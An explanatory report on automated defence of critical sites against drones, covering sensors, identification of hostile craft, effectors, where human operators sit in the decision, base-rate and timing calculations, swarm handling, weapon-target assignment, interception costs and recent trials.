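# Fully autonomous defence of critical sites against drones and other intruders by 2035

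## What an automatic defence of a site consists of, and where the human stands in it

An automatic site defence is a set of sensors, software and weapons that watches a bounded area and acts by itself against craft that enter without permission. The area, or protected zone, may be an airport, a power station, a military base, a port or a strip of border. Most such defences exist to stop drones and are called counter-drone systems. The survey *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)* (Wang, Liu and Song, 2020) defines one as a device that can lawfully and safely disable, disrupt or take control of an uncrewed aircraft. It divides the system into a part that detects drones and a part that stops, or "mitigates", them. In most systems a person stands between the two parts. Whether a site could do without that person by 2035 is an open question that depends a good deal on what the person does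 now.

Governments also plan much larger versions. In October 2025, European leaders announced a "drone wall", which Peter Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth, and two colleagues describe as a planned network of national systems along NATO's eastern borders. It would have the same parts as the defence of a single site.

*Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a guide from the US Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate for police and fire services that are buying equipment, lists four steps for dealing with a drone that enters a protected zone: detect, track, identify and mitigate. It assumes that an operator decides, between identification and mitigation, whether to act. Without an operator, the system must be built to make that decision, which gives five steps: detect, track, identify, decide and engage.

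The example here is a small quadcopter that anyone can buy. Such drones typically fly at 100 to 500 feet and 20 to 45 miles per hour, with an effective range of one to ten miles, according to *Small Drones, Big Problems*, Inside Unmanned Systems' account of the handbook that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force published in 2026. At 45 miles per hour, the drone covers a kilometre in about 50 seconds.

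### Detecting and tracking

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, which gives a drone's range, direction and speed whether or not it is transmitting. But a small airframe returns a weak echo, and buildings and trees hide it when it flies low. Air-defence radars also discard slow-moving echoes, because most slow things are clutter. When a crew relaxes that filter far enough to see a drone, the display fills with false returns, according to *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Watling and Bronk, 2024), a study for the London defence institute RUSI. Radars built to detect drones do better, and some pick up the flicker that spinning rotors add to the echo, which helps to tell a drone from a bird. Even so, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airports in *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019) that radar has difficulty with a drone that hovers or moves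 only vertically.

Radio-frequency receivers detect the radio link between a drone and its pilot, including the video the drone sends back, without transmitting anything themselves. According to the Department of Defense's March 2026 guide *Counter-UAS Operations*, the receiver measures a signal's frequency, bandwidth, modulation and timing, then compares the result with a library of known drones. With several antennas, it can also locate the drone and often the pilot. It cannot detect a drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting, or one steered through a fibre-optic cable, which a small drone can trail for up to 20 kilometres. An unfamiliar signal may match nothing in the library. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate found that radio noise inside a stadium rose by 10 decibels during a mass gathering, and estimated that this cuts a receiver's range to about 30 per cent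 of normal. Ten decibels means ten times the noise power, and a signal weakens with the square of distance, so the drone has to be √10, or about 3.2, times closer before the receiver can detect it.

Cameras, in visible light or infrared, show the drone's shape and anything slung beneath it. Their range is short, and fog, rain and dust obscure their view. They usually need another sensor to point them, and they can then switch to tracking a bird or an airliner that crosses the picture. Microphones are cheap and detect rotor noise well, but a single one gives only a direction. Wind and background noise are persistent problems, as *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) notes in proposing a new acoustic detector. Watling and Bronk rate microphones as reliable for a first alert but too slow to aim a weapon.

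Sites combine sensors because each type misses different things. The most useful pairing is a radio receiver with radar. According to *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025), an engineering paper on watching low airspace through mobile-phone networks, an active radio link is the easiest thing to detect, and radar finds the drone that has none. The software that fuses the sensors' reports must first work out which of them concern the same object. If it gets this wrong, one drone appears as two, or two as one. It then merges the matching reports into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. Suppose the quadcopter flies without transmitting. The radio receiver detects nothing, but the radar picks up a faint echo and the microphones give a bearing, which together are enough to point a camera at it.

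A weapon needs a more precise track than an alarm does. Usually, wide-area sensors supply a rough bearing, and a camera with a laser rangefinder supplies the precise direction and distance. Combining sensors also cuts false alarms. *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025), a survey of camera-based methods, reports that false alarms were high in the early systems that relied on radar or radio alone.

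The DHS Science and Technology Directorate has published sobering test results for several unnamed products on the market. One short-range radar located the drone at least once in 65 per cent of flights. With the drone in line of sight, the radar held a correct location 54 per cent of the time, and the median wait for a first location was 31 seconds, in which our quadcopter at full speed would travel some 600 metres. It identified the drone correctly in 20 of 132 attempts. In a test of a different product, which paired a radio receiver with a small radar, the receiver's median wait was 3 seconds and the radar's was 122, but the receiver has this advantage only while the drone is transmitting. These results are for single products, so a well-equipped site with layered defences may do better, but they show that the first two steps are not yet solved.

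### Unauthorised and hostile

Manufacturers use "identify" to mean assigning a drone to a type, or naming its make, model or radio modem. A defence must also establish whose drone it is and what it is being used for. The FAA stated in 2019 that detection systems could not determine intent or level of threat. Sensors have improved since, but better sensors address only part of the problem, because the same model of quadcopter can photograph a wedding or carry a grenade.

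Watling and Bronk argue that a drone's mission can't be inferred from its type, as a crewed military aircraft's usually can, because it depends on which module the drone is carrying. They propose inferring the mission from behaviour instead. A drone that hovers and transmits steadily is probably observing. One that transmits constantly on a fixed course at low altitude is probably a piloted attack drone, and one that flies fast and straight with little or no transmission is probably a one-way attack drone on a programmed route. These rules are sensible for a front line but weaker near a power station, because a drone inspecting a pipeline also flies low and straight.

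An unauthorised platform is any craft in the zone without permission, whether hostile, careless or lost. CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting infrastructure, distinguishes these cases in its *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025), which notes that most drone flights near such sites are probably harmless and legal. It advises site staff to log careless operators as non-suspicious, keep records of flights whose purpose they cannot determine, and call the police when they suspect a crime. CISA's warning signs include flights along the perimeter, hovering near windows, masked lights, dangling wires and the absence of Remote ID, the identity signal that drones broadcast. Any of these is a reason to look more closely, but a careless hobbyist with an old drone could show several at once.

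Most of the later difficulties come from treating unauthorised craft and hostile craft as one category. Software can judge well whether a craft is inside a boundary without permission, using its position and a list of permits. Judging whether it is hostile means inferring the intent of a person who may be miles away. A rule to engage every unauthorised craft is therefore easy to automate, but at a civil airport it would mostly hit drones flown by people who are foolish rather than hostile. A rule to engage only hostile craft would spare those drones, but it requires a judgement that the sensors do not supply. Over an army base under attack, the two rules would select nearly the same targets, because few innocent drones are flying there.

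It does not close entirely, because the defender's own drones are also in the air. Watling and Bronk recount how Iran's Revolutionary Guard sent an attack drone into a US base in Jordan along the route American drones used to fly home, and the defenders presumed it was one of theirs. Watling and Bronk also saw the opposite mistake in a large American exercise in 2024, when a counter-drone system classified friendly troops' personal radios as drones and promptly shut down a whole squadron's communications.

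### What the defence can do to the drone

The decision includes choosing an effector, meaning whatever acts on the intruder. This choice determines how quickly the drone stops, what falls and where. The table draws on the DHS Science and Technology Directorate and on Watling and Bronk, whose cannon ranges are an industry expert's estimates. The jammer range comes from *Counter-Drone Technologies* (2022), a briefing by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Newer jammers may have a longer range.

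| Effector | How it works | Reach | What becomes of the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | Drowns out the pilot's commands | Often 300 m or less | Lands, hovers, flies home or crashes |
| False satellite-navigation signals | Mislead the drone about its position | Varies with power | Drifts off course or flies into the ground |
| Takeover | Imitates the pilot's controller | Radio range, known protocols only | Lands where the defender chooses |
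| Net gun | Entangles the rotors | Up to 300 m | Drops close by |
| Interceptor drone | Rams the target or nets it | Varies with model and guidance | Falls, sometimes with the interceptor |
| Cannon | Bursts shells near the target | 1.5 km (30 mm) to 4 km (40 mm) | Falls in pieces |
| Laser | Burns through one drone at a time | Varies with power and weather | Falls; the beam travels on |
| Microwave weapon | Upsets electronics within a cone | Varies with power | Falls; other electronics in the cone may fail |

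Missiles have a longer range than any of these but cost far more than a quadcopter. Shoulder-fired heat-seeking missiles cannot lock onto a small electric drone.

The effectors differ less in speed than one might expect, except for the interceptor, which has to fly to its target. Radio and microwave energy arrives at once, although a jammed drone may then be slow to return to its launch point. A laser must keep its beam on the drone for a while. A cannon shell takes a second or two per kilometre.

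A disabled drone keeps moving forward as it falls. One that loses power at 500 feet and 45 miles per hour takes at least five and a half seconds to reach the ground, and without air resistance it would land about 110 metres further along its path. Drag shortens that distance, and wind shifts the landing point. Any explosives the drone carries fall with it. A net gun with a range of 300 metres therefore leaves little distance between where it can hit a drone and the site it protects.

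Some responses can be reversed, and the mildest is a warning. Air traffic control can call a lost private pilot on the radio, a patrol boat can hail a yacht, and either can escort the stray out of the zone. Drone pilots cannot receive commands from airspace authorities, which Wang and colleagues list among the basic difficulties, so somebody has to find them to warn them. Finding the pilot is what American state and local first responders do most often. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who directs the Pentagon's task force, calls it removing "the archer instead of the arrow". He told CTC Sentinel (2026) that within the previous day a team at a military installation had traced a ground control station and apprehended the pilot.

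Jamming only just counts as a reversible response. The defender can switch the jammer off, and a well-designed drone will have flown home unharmed, but a badly designed one may crash. The jammer also affects everyone else using the same frequencies, which may include Wi-Fi and mobile networks. GAO warned that a powerful jammer suited to a remote base could disrupt vital communications in a city or near an airport. Takeover does less harm where it works. Nets, guns, lasers, microwaves and ramming are irreversible, and so is sending the drone a false altitude reading that makes it fly into a hillside.

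Defences are moving away from reversible methods. Ross told CTC Sentinel that attacking the control link works very well on commercial drones but less well on modified ones, so his task force now targets what every drone must have: a body that sensors can observe, rotors, and some means of seeing where it is going. This is sound engineering, but it means that the defence has to rely more on irreversible responses as intruders become more capable, and a mistaken identification then does more harm.

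### The person at the console

Put the quadcopter 600 metres out, unauthorised, silent and heading for a fuel depot, with an interceptor drone ready on its rail.

Under human confirmation, often called "human in the loop", the system shows an operator the track and proposes a launch, but it launches an interceptor only after the operator approves that target. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the system launches by itself while the operator watches and can call the interceptor back. Under full autonomy, or "human out of the loop", nobody confirms or watches the engagement, though someone may read about it in the log afterwards.

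The first two differ in practice when the operator does nothing, because the drone flies on under confirmation but the interceptor hits it under supervision. Supervision also requires enough time for the operator to object. If the site had only a net gun, the quadcopter would be overhead 15 seconds after coming within the gun's range, and an operator who could not read the screen and act in that time would not really be supervising.

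A fully autonomous defence also depends on people, who draw the boundary of the zone, choose the hours, list the types of target and connect the effectors. Lee and his co-authors explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, as the principle that people should make the key decisions before, during and after the use of force. In a fully autonomous defence, people make those decisions only before and after force is used.

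These settings apply to each step separately, and real systems mix them. Detection is largely automatic already. Many systems swing a camera onto a radar contact without being asked, and some fixed net guns can aim and fire automatically. The Pentagon task force's handbook would put the limit at the decision. As Inside Unmanned Systems reports, it gives artificial intelligence the work of sorting and correlating sensor data and flagging anomalies, and leaves to people the choice of what to engage, though it expects wider latitude for autonomy in combat than at home. A site built on that pattern might run detection and tracking with full autonomy, identification under supervision and engagement under confirmation. The same site could let the software jam on its own authority and still require a person for the cannon, or change its settings when forty drones arrive instead of one. To call such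 a site "autonomous" says very little until one adds which step, and with which effector. (The UN talks on autonomous weapons are concerned with the later steps, where a machine identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator intervening.)

The steps depend on one another, however. An operator who confirms an engagement sees a symbol that software has already chosen. If the symbol marks the target as hostile, the operator is partly approving the software's conclusion and partly reaching their own. Automating identification therefore gives software part of the decision to engage, even where the rules reserve that decision for a person.

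### Intruders other than small drones

Most of the evidence concerns drones, and so does most of what follows, but boats also approach ports, vehicles drive at gates, and light aircraft stray over bases. Ross expects larger uncrewed ground vehicles, surface vessels and underwater craft to join the small drones. Watling and Bronk left uncrewed craft at sea out of their study as a substantively different problem, and results from drone trials do not carry over to them without fresh testing. A boat or a truck can stop and wait while someone asks questions, but an aeroplane cannot. The most important difference is that boats, vehicles and light aircraft may have people aboard. Mistakenly shooting down a light aircraft kills the pilot, whereas shooting down a harmless quadcopter destroys only property if the wreckage hurts nobody.

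Judging a defence of this kind requires evidence on three questions. The first is whether it stops intruders. Any that get through are called leakers, and a system that copes with one drone may still fail under saturation, when more arrive at once than it can handle. The second is whether it spares everything else. A defence that fires readily enough to let nothing past will commit more false engagements, using force against things it should have left alone. The third is whether a person who confirms or supervises makes either kind of error rarer or only slows the defence.

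## What calculation shows about time, false alarms and mass attacks

Four quantities largely determine whether a site can keep a person at the console: the seconds between detection and arrival, the share of alarms that are real, the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake, and the number of intruders that arrive at once. Anyone can work these out on paper. Inputs without a named source are illustrative, and results would differ for a site with different inputs.

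### Seconds from detection to arrival

A drone that flies straight in at speed v from range R arrives after R/v seconds. From 3 km at 20 metres per second, that is 150 seconds. From 1 km at 40 metres per second, it is 25. The defence cannot spend all of that time deciding, because it must first identify the object and the effector then needs time to work:

decision time = R/v − time to identify − time to engage

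*Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems Market Survey* (Brooks, Jacobus and colleagues, 2019), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, traces this reasoning to a method that engineers developed in the 1960s for guarding buildings. In that method, a response counts only if it arrives in time and with enough force.

Suppose identification takes 15 seconds and the site's interceptor drone flies at 40 metres per second. The interceptor must meet the intruder at least 300 metres out so that the wreckage falls short of the site, and it needs 7.5 seconds to fly that far. An intruder at 20 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time, so the site must launch the interceptor before the intruder comes within 450 metres. For an intruder at 40 metres per second, the limit is 600 metres.

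| Detection range and speed | Until the drone arrives | Until the last useful launch | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km, 20 m/s | 150 s | 127 s | 112 s |
| 3 km, 40 m/s | 75 s | 60 s | 45 s |
| 1 km, 20 m/s | 50 s | 27 s | 12 s |
| 1 km, 40 m/s | 25 s | 10 s | None (5 s too late) |
| 500 m, 20 m/s | 25 s | 2 s | None (13 s too late) |

With 112 seconds, a person can study the camera picture, check a list of permitted flights and telephone the control tower. With 45 seconds, they can look carefully at the picture and perhaps make one call. Twelve seconds is enough only if the picture is already on the screen and the operator is watching it. In the last two cases, removing the person would not help, because even software that decided instantly would launch too late.

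The speeds in the table are realistic. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) gives 5 to 20 metres per second for small, low-flying targets, and *Analytical performance evaluation of quantum radar architectures* (2026) gives 20 to 30 for typical commercial drones. Forty metres per second is above both ranges. The second paper also assumes that a defender needs at least 60 seconds' warning. At 20 to 30 metres per second, that means detecting the drone at least 1.2 to 1.8 km away.

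Sensors may not reach that far. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* reports UK Civil Aviation Authority tests in which standard airport radar could not reliably track small quadcopters beyond 500 metres. Radars built to detect drones do better. *μDopplerTag* (2026), a paper on making drones easier to recognise by radar, reports that a few vendors claim detection at 5 km, but that even advanced radars can usually pick up the rotor flicker that helps identify a drone only to about 1 km. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover the 4 km between those ranges, and during that time the operator may see a dot on the screen without knowing what it is. A camera can help identify it sooner. Watling and Bronk expect the ordinary optics on a weapon mount to find a drone within several kilometres once another sensor supplies an accurate bearing. Three kilometres is therefore a fair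 assumption on a clear day for a site where other sensors direct the cameras accurately, and 1 km is safer for most other sites.

Fifteen seconds for identification is also reasonable for good equipment. A commercial counter-drone radar described in *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) updates its tracks every 64 milliseconds to 1.3 seconds, so ten updates take at most 13 seconds. Radio methods vary more. *Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames* (2025) reports that earlier methods took 4.5 to 8.5 seconds to reach 95 per cent detection accuracy at 60 metres, a distance our drone covers in three seconds. *Detecting unmanned aircraft, and finding the operator*, an application note by the instrument maker Berkeley Nucleonics, gives calculated times for detecting a 645-microsecond radio burst that recurs every 600 milliseconds. A receiver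 that scans from frequency to frequency needs about 90 seconds to catch it with 90 per cent confidence, and one that listens without gaps needs about 0.6 seconds. A site that relied on the scanning receiver would use more than half of its 150 seconds before the operator had anything to confirm.

Estimates of how much time operators get differ. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, allow "a few tens of seconds" in many high-risk cases to detect, classify, escalate and respond. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, write that crews usually make the same decisions in minutes. Both estimates can be right, because Pettyjohn and Campbell include drones of up to 1,320 pounds, which a crew can often detect much farther out. Some of the delay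 is avoidable. Doroftei and colleagues attribute it partly to slow handover between sensors, distrust of the software and repeated checks on ambiguous alerts. They found that operators saved time when the camera turned automatically to the track they selected.

A person who needs t seconds to confirm a target uses up v × t metres of sensor range, where v is the drone's speed in metres per second. Ten seconds uses 200 metres against a drone flying at 20 metres per second, and a minute of careful checking uses 2.4 km against one flying at 40. A site that can detect and identify drones that much farther out can keep the person without losing any time. Removing the person helps only where the time left is more than zero but less than a person needs. If the interceptor in the fourth row is replaced with a cannon, which can wait until the drone is 300 metres away, about two seconds remain, which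 is enough for software but not for an operator.

### Ten hostile tracks among ten thousand

Suppose that in a year the sensors follow 10,000 harmless tracks (including birds, permitted drones and strays) and 10 hostile ones. The software recognises 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the harmless ones as hostile. If the site engages everything the software marks as hostile, it makes about 10 correct engagements and 100 false ones. Only 9 per cent of its engagements are correct, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of tracks correctly.

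The cause is the ratio of harmless to hostile tracks. With H hostile tracks, B harmless ones, a detection rate d and an error rate e on harmless tracks,

share of engagements that are right = dH / (dH + eB)

For that share to reach 99 per cent, the system could make no more than 0.1 false engagements a year alongside its 9.9 right ones. With 10,000 harmless tracks, that means an error rate of 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than the 1 per cent assumed above. Better detection would barely help, because even perfect detection would add only 0.1 right engagements a year.

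An error rate that low is also very hard to demonstrate. For 95 per cent confidence, the system must process about 300,000 harmless tracks without a mistake, and this site would need thirty years to supply that many. Thirty sites could pool a year's records, but only if their birds, buildings and air traffic were similar enough for the results to carry over. Brooks and colleagues noted in 2019 that every counter-drone technology tested by then had produced some false or nuisance alarms. They also warned that when such alarms are frequent, staff lose confidence in the system and ignore it or turn it off.

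Ten thousand harmless tracks a year is plausible for a busy site. The peace research institute PRIO reports that Norwegian police detected 125 drone flights around Oslo's main airport in one July, only two of them approved. That rate would give 1,500 flights a year, probably fewer given the winters, not counting any birds or aircraft that the sensors mistake for drones. The number of hostile tracks is much less certain, and it matters more. If the same site came under regular attack, with 1,000 hostile tracks a year, the same software would make 990 correct engagements and 100 false ones, so 91 per cent would be correct. A system that works well in a war can therefore be unusable at an airport, even though its accuracy is the same.

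If a person reviews each alarm and catches 90 per cent of the software's errors, false engagements fall from 100 to 10, but about half of all engagements are still wrong. For 99 per cent of engagements to be right with this person's help, the software's own error rate would have to be 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the person never dismisses an alarm about a real attacker.

It assumes, too, that the person is as good at catching the software's errors as at catching errors in general, which is doubtful, because the software errs most on tracks that are hard to judge. Suppose 40 of the 100 false alarms are easy, such as a gull that anyone can recognise on camera, and 60 are hard, such as a police drone that approaches low and fast and is missing from the list of permits. If the person catches 90 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones, 4 and 48 remain. The site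 still makes 52 false engagements, and only 16 per cent of all its engagements are right. Better software makes this worse in one respect. It eliminates the easy errors first, so the person's catch rate on the remainder tends towards 20 per cent even if the person is as alert as ever. (A tendency to accept the machine's recommendation would lower it further.)

Attackers can also get through when a person and the software make the same error. In Watling and Bronk's example from Jordan, an attack drone flying the route that American drones took home would have misled both a person and a program. A second reviewer is useful only if they have different evidence. Brooks and colleagues suggest verifying an alarm with a camera or another sensor that works on a different physical principle. For example, an operator can check the software's radar-based judgement by looking at a camera image of the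 object, but not by looking only at the software's symbol for it.

### How sure the defence must be before it fires

No site needs the same certainty for every kind of engagement. Let P be the probability that a track is hostile, L_wrong the loss from a false engagement and L_miss the loss from a leaker. Engaging risks an expected loss of (1 − P) × L_wrong, and holding fire risks P × L_miss. Engaging is better when the first product is smaller, that is, when

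P > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss)

For an airport in peacetime, this example assumes that wrongly firing a cannon causes an average loss of $10 million. Most such shots do no harm, but in a few cases a shell or falling debris hits an aircraft. It puts the loss from a drone that gets through at $2 million, since most people who deliberately fly drones at airports cause delays and no deaths. The threshold for firing is then 10/12, or 83 per cent, so an alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time does not justify firing the cannon.

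At a power station under siege, a false engagement might destroy a friendly drone worth $50,000, while an attacker that gets through might destroy a transformer and cut power to a city, at a cost of $20 million. The threshold for firing therefore falls to 0.25 per cent. With 1,000 hostile tracks among 11,000, any track has a 9 per cent chance of being hostile before the software examines it, so the rule would allow firing at every track.

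That conclusion is a warning about the inputs. If one harmless track in a thousand is a medical helicopter, the average loss from a false engagement is far above $50,000, and a site should set a separate threshold for anything large enough to carry people. The airport figure is just as sensitive. If "hostile" meant an attempt to bring down an airliner, L_miss might be $500 million, and the threshold would drop to 2 per cent, low enough for the 9 per cent alarm to justify firing. Two people who disagree about arming an airport may therefore agree entirely about the sensors and differ over what the intruder is likely to be doing. (The law also restricts what a defender may trade against property, whatever the sums come to.)

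The simple rule leaves out the cost of a shot and the chance that it fails. If a shot costs c and stops the intruder with probability p, the threshold becomes (L_wrong + c) / (L_wrong + p × L_miss). A cannon that stops the intruder half the time raises the airport's threshold from 83 to 91 per cent even if the ammunition costs nothing, because firing puts bystanders at the same risk for half the expected benefit.

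A reversible first response changes the result much more than a better weapon does. Brooks and colleagues rank responses by their potential for collateral damage: warn the pilot, jam the drone's video, take over its controls, jam its control link, catch it in a net. A counter-drone guide described in Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly treats shooting as a last resort, after measures that deter or disrupt the intruder and buy time.

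Suppose the airport can take over a drone's controls and land it, and that doing this to a harmless drone costs $5,000 in complaints and inspection. A takeover is then worth trying if the chance that the object is hostile exceeds about a quarter of one per cent, and for this alarm the chance is 9 per cent. The attempt also helps separate hostile drones from harmless objects. Say it removes 95 of the 100 harmless objects but only 2 of the 10 hostile drones, because a serious attacker is more likely to fly without a radio link. Of the 13 tracks left, 8 are hostile, or 62 per cent, which is still below the 83 per cent needed to fire. If a person with a camera then rejects nine in ten of the remaining harmless tracks, the hostile share rises to 94 per cent and the airport may fire. If those tracks are hard to judge and the person rejects only half, the share is 76 per cent, which is too low to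 fire.

The 95 per cent figure is generous, because takeover has no effect on a gull, and a survey drone on a programmed route will keep flying as an attacker would. Takeover also takes time. *Mitigating drone threats why speed and range are key*, by the manufacturer Sentrycs, claims that it usually needs less than three seconds, at up to 2 to 3 km in open areas. Even if trying it and watching the result took 20 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would advance only 400 metres. A site that detects drones at 3 km has time for this, but one that detects them at 1 km has only the 12 seconds in the table and must use force without trying takeover first, or let the drone in.

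### Thirty intruders in a minute

An operator who needs 10 seconds for each target can confirm six a minute. If thirty drones arrive within a minute, one every two seconds, the queue grows by four every 10 seconds. If each drone must be confirmed within 112 seconds of appearing, even an operator who never tires and always chooses a target that there is still time to stop can confirm at most 17 of the 30. If the limit is 12 seconds, the maximum is 7. Better displays help slightly. Doroftei and colleagues recommend grouping alerts and measuring the time from alert to verified decision while tens of tracks are on the screen. Keeping up with the arrivals would take five such operators, who would also need a way to divide the targets without duplicating or missing any.

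Even with no person involved, a laser that needs five seconds to burn through one drone and swing to the next can stop only twelve a minute, so a queue forms if drones arrive faster than that. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider high-power microwaves the only technology that can stop a large swarm of small drones at once, though the microwaves are effective only within a few kilometres.

As a middle course, the operator can approve the engagement of a whole raid at once. The operator confirms that a raid is in progress and authorises the software to engage everything of a given size that comes from a given direction, below a given height, for the next 90 seconds. One decision of perhaps 20 seconds replaces thirty that would take five minutes in total. This combines human confirmation of the raid with supervision or full autonomy for each target.

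The base rates favour this arrangement. If 30 hostile drones and 2 harmless aircraft are in the approved area, 94 per cent of the tracks are hostile before the software judges any of them. A 1 per cent error rate on the two harmless tracks means one false engagement in fifty such raids. Delegating to software is therefore least dangerous during a mass attack, when the operator struggles most to keep up, provided that the authority lapses when the raid ends. Outside evidence can also help the operator judge whether a raid is under way, since a neighbouring site or a higher headquarters can often say whether 30 drones are coming. But one wrong answer affects every track in the area. An operator who mistakes a flock of geese, or a formation of returning friendly drones, for a raid has authorised 30 false engagements. Where the site has only 12 seconds, the operator cannot decide in time, so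 a commander would have to give the authority in advance, and the defence would be fully autonomous for as long as that authority lasted.

### Layers that fail together

Sites layer their defences so that later ones can stop what earlier ones miss. If each of n layers independently stops a drone with probability p, the chance that a drone passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. Three layers that each stop 80 per cent of drones let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Of thirty drones, an average of 0.24 get through. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.992^30, or 21 per cent, which is a serious risk if one drone is enough to destroy a fuel depot.

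Independence is the weak assumption. All three layers may depend on one radar, one power supply or one program that labels tracks. Let s be the probability that this common part fails and every layer fails with it. The leak rate becomes

s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)^n

With s at 5 per cent, the leak rate rises sevenfold, from 0.8 to 5.8 per cent. A fourth layer lowers it only to 5.2 per cent, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 5 per cent. The leak rate is an average across raids. If the common failure is a dead radar, all thirty drones get through in one raid out of twenty, and almost none get through in the others.

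Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore recommend layered defences with several types of sensor and effector, and shelters to protect against drones that get through. They also warn against relying on microwaves alone, because these weapons have a short range, and if they fail, the drones are too close for another attempt. Removing the operator can create another way for all the layers to fail together. If the same software identifies targets for the jammer, the gun and the interceptors, a hostile drone that it labels as friendly gets past all three.

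### Which weapon for which intruder

Once a site has several effectors and many intruders, something must match them up. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, from the Glushkov Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, states it for the defence of critical sites. Let a_i be the value at stake from intruder i, p_ij the chance that one weapon of type j stops it, x_ij the number of such weapons fired at it, and D_j the stock of that type. The task is to choose whole numbers x_ij that

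minimise Σ_i a_i × Π_j (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij), with Σ_i x_ij ≤ D_j for every weapon type j

The product is the chance that every weapon fired at intruder i misses, so the sum is the expected loss from intruders that get through. Norkin also considers versions that add the cost of the weapons fired, or that cap the chance of missing any one especially dangerous intruder.

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) notes that assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters at the scale of one site. Norkin solved an approximate version with 14 targets and 65 weapons of three types in about 0.185 seconds on an ordinary laptop. Because a raid changes as it unfolds, the defence in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) repeats the assignment at short intervals. No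 operator could do this by hand for thirty drones, which makes it the clearest case for leaving a task to software.

But good allocation can't make up for weak weapons. In Norkin's solution, the chance of missing a target ranged from 6 per cent for the easiest to 80 per cent for two of the hardest. The software solves the problem in a fifth of a second, but its answer also depends on a_i and p_ij, which people must estimate beforehand. If the software mistakes a decoy for the most valuable target, it will assign the best weapons to the decoy.

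Coordination helps considerably even when all the weapons are alike. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that a defence firing identical interceptors in a single salvo should spread them as evenly as possible across the threats. With 18 interceptors against 20 threats, each interceptor 90 per cent likely to hit, an average of 3.8 threats get through with an even spread and 8.7 with random assignment. Crews who choose targets without talking to one another may come closer to the random result, since several will fire at the same drone. When m interceptors, each with probability p of hitting, face a larger number n of threats, the lowest possible average number that get through is n − mp. A site with 20 interceptors that each hit 80 per cent of the time would therefore let through 14 of our 30 drones on average, even with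 perfect allocation.

Waiting to see whether the first shot hits saves ammunition. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping an intruder, firing two at once stops 96 per cent of intruders. Firing a second only after the first misses stops the same share, but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors instead of 2. However, a drone keeps flying while the system checks the first shot, which may not leave enough time to fire again.

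### What an interception costs

A defence that keeps firing until it hits spends an average of c/p to stop one drone, where c is the cost of each shot and p is the probability that it hits. Pettyjohn and Campbell put the price of guided rockets at less than $20,000 each and short-range missiles at $450,000 to $1 million. With an 80 per cent chance of hitting, a $20,000 rocket costs $25,000 per interception and a $450,000 missile about $560,000. Against a quadcopter worth $2,000, the defender spends more than 12 times the drone's value with the rocket and about 280 times with the missile.

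Such ratios matter when attacks continue, because the side with the cheaper weapons can keep buying them for longer. They don't settle whether to fire, since a missile that saves a $20 million transformer is worth its price whatever the drone cost. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* describes a hypothetical defender who makes 1,000 missiles a month, each 95 per cent likely to hit, and an attacker who flies 5,000 drones a month. By Hong's formula, at least 4,050 drones would get through each month. Lasers and microwaves don't depend on a stock of missiles, but they are expensive to buy, so a site must use them often before the cost per interception falls.

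False alarms raise the cost of each real interception. If a share r of engagements are against hostile drones, that cost is c/(p × r), not counting any damage the mistakes cause. At the peacetime site where 9 per cent of engagements are right, the cost of a rocket interception rises from $25,000 to about $278,000.

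## Trials of sensors, classifiers and interceptors

The calculations above had to use assumed figures for how often software misjudges a track and how often an interceptor hits. Such figures should come from trials. The trials of 2025 and 2026 show fairly well how closely a machine can follow a drone once people have picked it as the target. They give a rough idea of how often an interceptor hits, and almost no idea of how often an automatic defence would attack something harmless.

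### Following a drone

*Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small drone, built at Drexel University in Philadelphia, that guards a boundary like a goalkeeper. An onboard neural network marks the intruder in each frame from the drone's camera. The controller then moves the defender sideways, up or down until the intruder is in the centre of the picture, which puts the defender in its path. The defender never flies forward to attack. The team tested it in a hall of about 20 by 40 metres, where a pilot flew a DJI Neo, a light quadcopter with guarded propellers, on a weaving path towards the boundary.

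In one flight of 104 seconds, the software issued 3,326 position reports, and 92.2 per cent of them contained a valid detection. That figure measures only tracking, and Yousuf and colleagues give no rate of successful blocking for their several trials because the outcome depended on the pilot and on people stepping in for safety. They also limited the defender's sideways speed to 1.6 metres per second. An intruder at 20 metres per second would cross the length of the hall in two seconds, while the defender could move 3.2 metres.

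Even so, the equipment has improved a good deal. A 2019 drone hunter that Yousuf and colleagues use for comparison processed 8 frames a second, and its accuracy fell to 77 per cent against cluttered backgrounds. SCOUT's detector processes 48 frames a second on the drone's onboard computer.

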